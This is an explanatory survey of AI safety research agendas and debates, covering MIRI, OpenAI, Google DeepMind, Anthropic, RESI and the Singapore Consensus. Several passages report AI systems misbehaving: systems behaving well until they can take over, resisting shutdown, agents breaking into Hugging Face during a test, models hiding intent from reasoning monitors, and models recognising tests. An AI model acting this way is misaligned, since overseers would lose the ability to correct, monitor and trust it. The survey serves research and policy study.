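Most earlier technical problems belong in the first row. The office-cleaning robot has one designer with one task in mind, and the robot with the cauldron has one set of programmers. Critch and Krueger questioned whether solving this case would be enough. Suppose two rival companies each have an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. Both owners would like both companies to test their products for another year, but each knows that a company that waits alone will lose the market, so both tell their AIs to go ahead. Neither owner gets the outcome both preferred, even though the AIs are perfectly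 aligned, and more obedient systems would only carry out the race more efficiently.

Several of the dangers that Critch and Krueger described could arise this way, including unsafe development races, people losing their economic role, people becoming too dependent on AI to manage without it, and somebody deliberately releasing a system that can't be stopped.

Commercial incentives also give us reason to expect too little work on the later rows. A company can sell an assistant that understands its user, so it will pay for much of the research in the first row anyway. A customer who will pay for good relations among everybody's assistants is harder to find. Critch and Krueger declined to rank their directions, though, and they didn't claim that the first row, which is the longest, was unimportant.

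Companies compete while they are building AI systems, and the race affects how carefully they build them. This is a reason not to wait until the first row is solved before studying society and government. The argument for waiting is that people can't carry out any agreement about what their systems should do until someone can make one system do what one person wants. Aligned systems might even solve the remaining problems by helping their owners negotiate.

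A less obvious objection is that research on cooperation between AI systems could make them better at cooperating against people. Critch and Krueger discussed the possible side effects of every research direction on their list, a precaution that other agendas could include.

### Should safety and ethics be one field?

Critch and Krueger also thought that present-day ethical problems could become threats to human survival. Unfair or unaccountable AI systems do not threaten humanity now, but they might if they ran much of the world. On this view, researchers who study discrimination by today's software share some problems with researchers who study superintelligence.

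Researchers rarely address AI safety and AI ethics together. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 by twelve machine-learning, language-processing and specialist conferences. They searched for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, then used a language model to discard papers that weren't really about either. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and just under 10% both.

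Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom, using the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were between authors in the same field, compared with about half if authors had paired up at random. The rate was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall rate is higher than both because a collaboration between the two fields counts once in the total but lowers both fields' rates.

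The divide is real, but the headline figure probably makes it look cleaner than it is. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of these 4,564 authors as having used both safety and ethics terms in their work. The percentages fit a network with only two kinds of author, so they apparently either leave out this 51% or assign each of them to one side.

The evidence that the links are fragile is also mixed. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. But removing the 100 best-connected authors raised the 83.1% figure only to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. Most networks would lose some links between groups if their best-connected 9% of members were removed.

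People can also learn from a field without writing papers with its members. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence, but co-authorship doesn't show when a safety researcher uses a method from a paper on fairness.

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh questioned the boundary in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research on AI safety. They found extensive work on practical problems with existing systems, such as resisting deliberate attacks and understanding how models work. They concluded that identifying safety with existential risk could drive away researchers who care about safety but doubt that AI will cause extinction, and could make them resist useful safety measures. Their evidence shows that much safety research does not depend on the argument about existential risk. However,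 a search that favours peer-reviewed work will tend to miss research on superintelligence, much of which first appears in reports and forum posts.

Roytburg and Miller traced the separation to two complaints. Many ethics researchers think talk of extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people AI already harms, often members of marginalised groups. Many safety researchers think calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for engineers to act on.

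Critics sometimes add that AI companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that researchers without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Company leaders had also given the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but they can still draw attention away from other problems.

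Dafoe's 2017 talk suggests a better defence of giving extreme risks their own researchers. Most wars are fairly small, but the two world wars caused most of the deaths, so someone who studied only typical wars would miss most of the harm. Unlike historians of the world wars, AI researchers have no past catastrophe to study, but the comparison still shows why a field might reasonably concentrate on rare events.

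Keeping the fields apart makes the most sense where their questions differ. A researcher studying whether a hiring program discriminates needs data on applicants and a knowledge of employment law, but a researcher studying whether a model behaves well only when its input suggests it is being monitored doesn't need either. Merging the fields would make both researchers spend time on questions they can't answer. Separation is hardest to justify where the fields share questions. Roytburg and Miller pointed out that ethicists who want AI decisions to be transparent and safety researchers who study interpretability are both trying to understand opaque models. Both groups also need people to supervise complex systems reliably. Joint projects on these topics would bring most of the benefits of a merger without requiring agreement about which harms matter most.

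### Should slowing AI down come before technical research?

By 2025, MIRI had gone from writing technical agendas to arguing that none would succeed in time. *The Problem*, which it posted that February, argues that an AI can only do long and complicated tasks if it keeps pursuing its objective despite obstacles, including people who try to change its goal or switch it off. Developers therefore need to give a superintelligence the right goals from the start, but their methods train behaviour and leave the goals behind it uncertain. Natural selection similarly favoured people who had many children, yet it left them with a taste for sugar and fat, which junk food exploits.

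On this argument, testing can't remove the uncertainty because, as Bostrom had warned, a system with bad goals may behave well until it can take over. Watching it is like judging a candidate for high office by how they play a board game when they know you are watching. The first real test comes when the system is powerful enough to win, and by then a mistake can't be corrected. MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

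MIRI doubted that alignment research would succeed even if governments funded a crash programme. It thought too few experts could pick out the sound proposals when researchers had strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own. It also expected that the work might take several generations of researchers. As a further reason for doubt, it cited OpenAI, which announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later after a wave of resignations. That history is a good reason to doubt that companies will protect such research when they are busy, but it is weak evidence of how hard the research is.

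MIRI therefore wanted an international "off switch", the ability to shut down or ban advanced AI projects. Governments would have to identify the relevant companies, track the hardware, move advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and set up a chain of command for ordering a shutdown. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research adds efforts to move key researchers into safer work and limits on publishing algorithms that would let people build superintelligence with much less computing power.

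This programme also has a selection problem, because officials would have to judge which inspection schemes work. But they could test a scheme by hiring people to try to cheat it. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on a superintelligence, so MIRI's distinction between the two kinds of work is reasonable.

The usual objection is that a worldwide halt is politically impossible. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by the group's founder, Katja Grace, criticizes a double standard. In technical alignment, "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts", whereas people treated the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason not to think about it. She was right that few people had examined the option carefully. Slowing AI also has more powerful supporters now. *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026) covers an essay in which Dario Amodei,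 now chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI development is moving at an unsafe pace. Amodei led the work on the 2016 list of concrete problems.

### What if the race continues?

Many people who put technical work first agree that a pause would be best but want a plan in case it doesn't happen. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, described two plans. Under Plan A, people work for a global pause, ideally lasting decades, and use the time to study alignment. Under Plan C, the race goes on, and the most careful companies stop just before superintelligence and spend whatever lead they have, perhaps two or six months, on alignment research with the help of very advanced AI. Alexander called Plan C dangerous but couldn't think of much better if a pause fails.

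Simple arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Let q be the chance of a global pause, a the chance that things go well with one, and c the chance that they go well without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is qa + (1 − q)c. With illustrative values of 10% for q, 80% for a and 20% for c, it is 26%. Raising q by one percentage point adds 0.6 points, and raising c by one point adds 0.9. In this example, a good outcome is much more likely with a pause, but a point of progress on Plan C is worth more because a pause is unlikely.

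The choice therefore depends on how much it takes to gain each point. MIRI's case requires both that c is low and that more research would hardly raise it. Someone like Alexander disagrees with the second claim.

Alexander criticized SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the view that careful companies must stop at once, whatever their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit. He thought this would sacrifice Plan C for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

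The researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answered that a company could pause on better terms, by moving its staff to alignment and product work and starting training again if nobody followed. This would do considerably less harm to Plan C, though the company would have to judge whether its rivals were really pausing. Irving thought that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence, so he disputed Alexander's claim that they would more readily agree to pause if others did.

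Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argued on moral grounds, which the arithmetic doesn't capture, that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason not to. He also noted that the practical differences were smaller than they looked, since Alexander still supported a global pause.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argued that stopping AI too little would be vastly worse than stopping it too much. She thought people would probably restart something so valuable, and compared the worry that they wouldn't to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never being warm again. Her argument is strong against worrying about slightly excessive regulation, but weaker against Alexander's fear that only the careful companies would stop.

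In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated the question by exchanging private statements and revising them until both were content to publish. When the exchange appeared on 28 November, they reported that they had persuaded each other on many points. Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026) is an AI-written satirical summary of the debate, so its account should be treated with caution. In that account, one side held that activism for a slowdown is undervalued and deserves more money at the margin, while the other held that the answer varies from project to project. The summary also mentions an argument that some alignment work does harm because it hides signs of misalignment that would otherwise frighten people into caution, and a reply that withholding such work until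 the last minute would be reckless.

Both eventually recommended working on alignment and a slowdown at the same time. Each kind of work needs the other. MIRI wants a halt to last until scientists agree that they can build superintelligence safely, and reaching that agreement requires technical research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, named three things that safe development depends on: learning to build more capable systems safely, judging how risky a given step would be, and being able to hold back when it is too risky. Holding back requires companies and governments to act, so an agenda that left them out would lack one of the three.

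Judging the risk may deserve more attention than it gets. According to Barlark, one of the two debaters gave top priority to finding out whether alignment results from today's models predict anything about superhuman ones. If they do, more research could raise the odds of success even in a race; otherwise, MIRI's case for stopping first becomes much stronger.

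## What do laboratories and governments now list as priorities?

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein favoured research on problems that people could not safely leave to a later AI. OpenAI proposed in 2023 to have an AI do most of the work of solving alignment. Since then, the leading AI companies have published several descriptions of the research they want, and a conference organised by Singapore has tried to merge many of the existing lists of research priorities into one.

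### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI expected training on human feedback to stop working once people could no longer supervise the systems reliably, and it gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. It targeted superintelligence rather than AGI because it didn't know how fast AI would develop and wanted to prepare for the harder case.

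The team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems step by step. But the automated researcher itself had to be trustworthy, so the plan had three parts:

- Training: AI systems would help people evaluate the work of other AI systems, and the team would study how models behave on tasks that people can't supervise.
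- Validation: the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model.
- Stress testing: the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

This plan is attractive because people can check the work of a human-level researcher much better than that of a superintelligence. But an early error could affect every later system. Human researchers could rerun the automated researcher's experiments but might not notice that it had studied the wrong problem, which is close to what worried Soares and Fallenstein.

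OpenAI also defined success, which few earlier agendas had done. A solution had to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine-learning and safety communities.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. That amount would become a smaller share of the company's computing power as the total grew. If the total doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 1.25% of the total four years later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it received nothing close to the promised amount. One of them said that nobody had explained how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips.

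Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied by describing an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones.

The team had too little time and computing power to show whether AI can do alignment research. What happened to the team does show that publishing a research agenda only weakly commits a company to following it.

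### What OpenAI publishes in 2026

OpenAI has not replaced the 2023 plan with a document of similar scope. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists no public alignment agenda for OpenAI. The company's current priorities are spread across executives' essays, job advertisements and a research blog that it describes as "informal updates".

Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, made "an automated AI researcher" the first of OpenAI's three main goals and thought that AI systems might do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that people would need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. The automated researcher proposed in 2023 was supposed to work on alignment, but this one would work on AI research in general, so it would also speed up the progress that makes alignment urgent.

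In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that OpenAI was working towards AI that improves itself because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He said he did not mean that faster progress was the right choice for researchers collectively.

The essay is the closest thing OpenAI has to an agenda. In it, Pachocki divided alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles, such as honesty, when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. He considered value alignment more important in the long run. One of his examples was a July 2026 incident, reported by METR that August, in which agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents followed a rule against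 tricking people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

OpenAI's main way of checking alignment has been to read the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The company tries not to reward or penalise that text, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

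An outside researcher can learn from this essay what worries OpenAI, but not which experiment to run next. The company's other documents help only a little. *Researcher Alignment Science*, a job advertisement, describes a team working on instruction-following, honesty and robustness, for example by training models to confess afterwards when they have taken shortcuts. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, a British government fund. In it, the company suggested that laboratories do the research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers explore theories and concepts, including ideas that would matter if today's methods stop working.

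### Google DeepMind's four risks

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed agenda that any of the three companies has published. It covers only severe harm, meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity, because companies can't wait for a catastrophe and learn from it. They can handle many ordinary risks by releasing a product in stages and fixing what goes wrong. The paper sorts the sources of severe harm by who or what is at fault, because a malicious person and a malicious AI require different defences.

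| Risk | What happens | Example | In the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to do harm | It helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it | It overloads a power line that needs maintenance | No |
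| Structural risks | People, organisations or AIs do harm together, with no single one at fault | Competition pushes every company to cut corners | No |

Shah and colleagues said that these areas don't cover everything and that they overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to help it escape the company's computers. Pachocki expects the boundary between misuse and misalignment to blur further, because an AI trained to do harm may go beyond what its operator wanted.

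Google DeepMind's approach to misuse is to test whether a model has dangerous abilities and, if it does, to keep bad actors from using them. For misalignment, it has two lines of defence. The first is to train the model well, which requires people to judge work they can't fully understand. To help, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers that a human judge would otherwise miss. The second is AI control, which is meant for cases where that training fails.

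The choice of methods rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

- Developers will keep using roughly the current methods, so safety techniques should fit into them.
- AI will not stop at the human level, so people will need help from AI to supervise it.
- Powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so developers must be able to put safety measures in place at short notice.
- AI could speed up AI research, which would leave people less time to react and might require AI to do some of the safety work.
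- Abilities will not jump suddenly as computing power and research effort increase gradually, so researchers can test their methods as they go.

Shah and colleagues' plan relies heavily on the last assumption, which limits how much abilities change for a given increase in resources but not how quickly the resources increase. Suppose a laboratory has a year to study each new level of ability. If automation makes research twelve times faster, the steps stay the same size but the laboratory has only a month for each. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption puts no limit on speed. Their plan therefore depends on testing becoming faster too, and AI systems would probably have to do much of it.

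Shah and colleagues explicitly left out mistakes. They expected severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely, because ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. The comparison with humans isn't entirely reassuring, because a thousand copies of one model could make the same mistake at once, whereas a thousand human operators usually make different ones.

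Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" leaves out structural risks because they often require new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't create. It also calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. Dafoe, who wrote the 2018 governance agenda, co-wrote the paper, so the omission reflects a division of labour rather than a lack of interest.

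Shah and colleagues left new risks from superintelligence to future work, which is the most important omission for the control problem. They focused on a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought agent foundations and formal methods were worth funding as longer-term bets, but not as the main approach of a company that might need its safety measures soon. Their agenda mostly covers the period just before superintelligence, which is reasonable if lessons from that period also apply to superintelligence and there is time to use them.

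One commenter on *Google DeepMind*, a forum post about the paper, liked the plan but thought the company's safety work depended more on whether its leaders would accept moderately costly measures than on the plan. The end of Superalignment makes that worry plausible, although that happened at OpenAI.

According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026), the company accepts in a 35-page report that nobody may ever fully solve alignment, and it plans for AI agents that act like untrustworthy employees. The report develops the second line of defence in the company's 2025 agenda and does not replace the other parts.

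### Anthropic's tasting menu

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from January 2025, is a loose list of problems that members of the company's alignment team thought were important. The team sorted the problems into categories and called the result a "tasting menu". The list includes many topics the team wanted to see progress on but had no capacity to pursue, so outsiders can use it to find gaps. It does not describe Anthropic's own plans.

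The team's main assumption is that AI will have radically transformed the world by the time it poses catastrophic risks. The team therefore looked for research that people could do now and that developers would still find useful then. The six main headings are: evaluating capabilities, evaluating alignment (including research on what models are "thinking"), AI control, scalable oversight, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks) and miscellaneous topics.

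Several of the headings correspond to reasons for believing that a system is safe: it may lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, it may be aligned well enough not to try, or safeguards may be able to stop it. Anthropic thought that current systems were safe mainly because they lacked dangerous abilities, and that this would not last.

Scalable oversight can also be described mathematically. Let R be the reward that fallible people give an answer, and R\* the reward they would give if they made no mistakes. Suppose a correct answer scores 0.7 on R and 1 on R\*, while a persuasive but flawed one scores 0.9 on R and 0.2 on R\*. Training on R teaches the model to give the flawed answer. A model that can predict R − R\* can find such cases deliberately. One suggested line of research is to train a strong model on a weaker model's judgements and see whether it copies the weaker model's mistakes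 or outperforms it.

Anthropic lists risks from many interacting AIs under "Miscellaneous". It agrees that aligned systems could still fail together, but the topic doesn't fit its other headings, most of which concern a single model and its overseers. The topic is much more prominent in Critch and Krueger's list, where more than half of the research directions concern several people or several AI systems.

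The team had published no newer list on its blog as of July 2026, but its later work shows what it has pursued. Anthropic found in April 2026 that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents, which suggests that the miscellaneous topic deserved a more prominent place on the list. The same month, it reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with a weaker one's supervision. The Superalignment team had worked on the same problem, so Anthropic has carried out a small part of OpenAI's old plan. Experimenters can score progress on this problem, though, which makes it one of the easier parts of alignment to automate.

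### Starting from definitions

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wants to define safety properties exactly, state its assumptions, and design systems whose guarantees people can analyse before using them. It holds that finding and fixing faults cannot be enough. Testing can reveal a problem, but it can't rule out a whole class of problems. RESI's founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it.

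Cryptography is their model. People once invented codes, waited for someone to break them, and patched them. Modern cryptographers begin by defining security. In one standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages and receives the encryption of one of them. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess which message was encrypted with a probability more than negligibly above ½. Designers can then prove that a scheme meets this definition if some mathematical problem is as hard as they believe.

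Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful action. RESI therefore faces a difficulty that Russell and colleagues noticed in 2015, which is that a proof that a system meets a requirement is only as good as the requirement. RESI's approach looks more promising for narrower questions, such as whether a company has run a required test. Goldwasser helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A similar method might one day let a company prove that it had run the test without handing over its model.

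RESI also calls for research on whether guarantees still hold when people combine systems. For example, a filter might guarantee that no single answer contains instructions for a weapon, but several harmless-looking answers could together provide them.

RESI's approach resembles MIRI's early programme, because both put theory before testing and study systems that don't exist yet. But RESI plans to try its designs in real systems, and it treats a proof that something is impossible as a reason to restate the problem. It also intends to use AI at every stage, from suggesting ideas to checking proofs. That should speed up the mathematics, though choosing the right definitions may still take time. RESI's answer to its own question about whether this approach is fast enough was "It has to be". It had not yet chosen topics for its first working groups, so its case rests on what its founders achieved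 in another field.

### How researchers agreed on the Singapore Consensus

The company lists and RESI's programme each reflect the judgement of a few people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was an attempt to find out what a much wider group could agree on. Its planning committee had eight members, including Russell, Tegmark, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and two researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

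The committee first drafted a text combining the International AI Safety Report with thirteen other frameworks, including lists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments. It sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, and the writers revised the text over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The published account mentions no vote. Contributors spoke for themselves, so the document does not bind any company or government.

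The draft drew on existing lists, so its similarity to them is not independent evidence that they were right. The group was still impressively broad and included staff from the leading American companies, Chinese universities and several governments' AI safety institutes, along with Kalai, then at OpenAI, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

The 2025 edition had three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying that it meets the specification. Control covers monitoring a system after it is built and intervening when necessary. This area is broader than the research field also called "control" because it includes ordinary chatbot filters.

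The writers admitted that these areas overlap. Their example was a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. It belongs to development if one counts it as part of the system, and to control if one thinks of it as something added to the system from outside. (The diagram's caption gives different area numbers, apparently by mistake.)

### A fourth area in 2026

Participants from 13 countries met at a second conference in May 2026. Contributors included staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. In the report that followed in July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience a fourth area. In 2025 it had been a short topic within the control area. They said they made the change because incidents of misuse and malfunction had grown, which showed that prevention was not enough.

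Their evidence included an estimate that the number of realistic AI-made videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. The best argument for the change is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models. Users can also remove many of the open models' safeguards. If a dangerous ability will be freely available within a year, society has to prepare for it, however careful the leading companies are.

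That argument is much weaker for loss of control. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but people might be unable to recover if a superintelligence took over. Resilience research could still help by giving earlier warnings. Part of the new area examines how companies use their most capable models internally, where outsiders can't see them, and how much AI research those models already do.

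The main additions in the fourth area are ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions, and institutions to govern how agents deal with one another. The area also includes monitoring the spread and use of AI, which the 2025 edition listed under control.

Two smaller changes matter more for superintelligence. In 2025, the research listed under "AGI and ASI control problem" included better theoretical foundations for advanced agents. The corresponding 2026 heading, "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems", covers scalable oversight and the use of AI without goals of its own to guard AI agents, but no longer includes the theory of agents. Bengio and colleagues also warned that better oversight doesn't automatically improve safety, because developers could use it to build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

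The 2026 report gives more attention to models that can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that one of Anthropic's Claude models mentioned being in a test so often that its test results were not reliable evidence of alignment. This problem affects risk assessment in general and grows as models improve.

### The same research, sorted for governments

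Bengio and colleagues also arranged their priorities under seven policy areas, to help with research funding, technical standards and international coordination. These are cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. A government department can look up its own concern without knowing how engineers divide the field. Some kinds of research appear in several places:

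| Research | Place in the four areas | Place in the policy areas |
|---|---|---|
| Better tests of models | Risk assessment | Cyber, biological and chemical, mental health, agents, loss of control |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Development | Biological and chemical, child safety, open-weight models |
| Monitoring a system while it runs | Control | Agents, loss of control |
| Reporting incidents | Societal resilience | Cyber, mental health |

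The arrangement by policy area shows who has a reason to fund which research. Better tests would serve at least five of the seven areas, so they should attract broad support. Control research provides priorities for only two, agents and loss of control. A ministry concerned with child safety or biological weapons would find little reason to support control research unless it read beyond its own section to the short list of topics that matter in every area.

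The section on loss of control covers tests, monitoring, trustworthy AI overseers and information about automated research, but it takes no priorities from the development area. Bengio and colleagues discussed research on building aligned systems elsewhere in their report, but somebody who read only this section could wrongly conclude that they thought governments should watch for misaligned systems and need not fund such research.

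### Can rivals share this research?

Both editions say that rival companies and countries have good reason to share much of this work. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft, but they cooperate on safety information because a crash can frighten passengers away from both. Bengio and colleagues thought that sharing would often put a competitor at little or no disadvantage.

This is convincing when research makes AI safer without making it much more useful. Companies don't benefit from having instructions for biological weapons in their training data, so they lose almost nothing by sharing the filters that remove them. They also lose little by agreeing on thresholds for unacceptable risk. There is also some evidence that rivals will cooperate on testing. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI assessed the alignment of each other's models and published their findings.

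It is less convincing for alignment itself. Pachocki wrote that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to progress in AI overall, and he gave training on human feedback as an example. A company that shares such a method also helps its rivals build better products. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid its models' written reasoning from users mainly to keep it useful for monitoring, but also to stop competitors from training their own models on it. This made the reasoning harder for outsiders to study.

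Countries face a similar problem with tests of dangerous abilities. A government may want to warn others that a new model could help criminals, but the 2025 edition noted that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. Reporting is also easier in aviation because regulators require companies to report accidents, whereas an AI company that volunteers a report may attract lawsuits and bad publicity that its silent rivals avoid.

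Hardware that can prove what a computer has been running, without revealing the program, might ease some of these conflicts. Bengio and colleagues listed it as a shared interest because it would let countries check one another's promises. It still needs a lot of engineering, and the countries would have to agree to install it.

### What a consensus tends to leave out

Bengio and colleagues reported strong agreement about research priorities, but said contributors disagreed about how to rank them. The 2026 report names some urgent subjects, including misuse, open-weight models and AI that resists oversight. These are so broad that they would give little help to a funder choosing a single project.

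The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought loss of control was implausible in the next several years, while others thought it likely. It concluded that the field needed better ways to assess the risk. Both sides can accept that recommendation, but someone who thinks the danger is imminent would probably want to spend much of the money on prevention.

Unpopular and long-term ideas are less likely to be included. When a draft starts from existing lists, an unusual topic gets in only if somebody argues for it and nobody influential objects. This may be one reason the theory of agents disappeared, although the published text gives no explanation. Choosing topics by broad support tends to remove neglected good ideas along with bad ones.

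The consensus also leaves out doubts about whether the whole programme can work in time. Bourgon contributed to the 2025 edition even though MIRI expected technical research to fail unless governments halted AI development. He could have thought every topic worth studying and still believed that the full list would not be nearly enough. Both editions excluded policy research, so comparing more research with a slowdown was outside their scope. The 2026 edition did warn that racing to build powerful AI could be against everyone's interests, and that technical solutions would be "far from sufficient" without good policies. Two months later, Pachocki went further and called for shared safety standards that developers would have to meet before they continued.

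## How are surveys of the whole field compiled, and how reliable are they?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes what its contributors want studied, but not who is already studying it or which projects have stopped. People turn to surveys of the whole field for that information. Some surveyors read as much as they can and sort it by hand, while others use software to group thousands of papers by their citations or wording.

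The main hand-sorted survey is the Shallow Review of technical AI safety, which first appeared in 2023. Gavin Leech, who co-wrote that edition, argued that improving how a field divides its resources requires knowing how it divides them now, and that most existing maps were too old to help. Arb Research, a research consultancy, produced the latest edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, with funding from Coefficient Giving. People planning training programmes for new researchers have used the review.

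The review sorts work into "research agendas", a term it uses for any line of research, whether or not anyone has written a plan for it. Arb grouped work by similar methods, similar aims or ties between the people involved. Some agendas, such as Anthropic's research on circuits (the parts of a neural network that carry out particular computations), are tightly organised. Others, such as the routine training that makes chatbots behave well, have no leader.

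The 2025 edition covers about 70 agendas. Arb spent about two hours on each, or roughly 140 hours in total, which is three and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. Arb called the review shallow because of the limited time and because its team were not specialists in most of the areas.

### How Arb compiled the 2025 edition

Arb collected links throughout the year. According to the *Methodology* page on the review's website, Arb looked for preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and for all papers by about 120 safety researchers. It also went through the Alignment Forum, LessWrong posts about AI, other people's lists of links, several conference pages and a year of Twitter.

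After the team found about 300 links by hand, it wrote software to fetch more. A language model then extracted details such as names and dates, removed pages that seemed irrelevant and suggested an agenda for each remaining page. Arb published about 3,300 candidate links. The finished review has about 800, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023.

The automated search systematically missed things. Arb therefore set the language model to discard pages cautiously, and people reviewed and re-sorted everything it kept. Their review could correct a paper's category but couldn't recover a paper the model had discarded.

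Team members divided the agendas among themselves. A typical entry summarizes the agenda, explains how the work might reduce risk, lists funders, published criticisms, recent papers and some researchers' names, and roughly estimates how many people work on it. Arb moved agendas with no public results that year to the end of the review, and put dead ones in a "graveyard". For most of the apparently inactive agendas, it first asked the people involved whether it had missed anything.

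Ten friends of the team who work in AI safety read the draft, which was about 80 pages long. Arb then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. Specialists are good at noticing missing papers and wrong summaries. They are probably less likely to volunteer that their own agenda has no future, so such checking improves the descriptions more than the criticisms. Arb found few technical criticisms and thought its coverage of them was poor.

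### Why the categories keep changing

The main headings have been different in every edition:

| 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand existing models | Understand existing models | White-box safety (interpretability) |
| Control the thing | Control the thing | Black-box safety |
| Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it |
| Theory | Theory | Theory |
| | Safety by design | Safety by construction |
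| | Miscellaneous | Multi-agent first |
| | | Evals |
| | | Labs |

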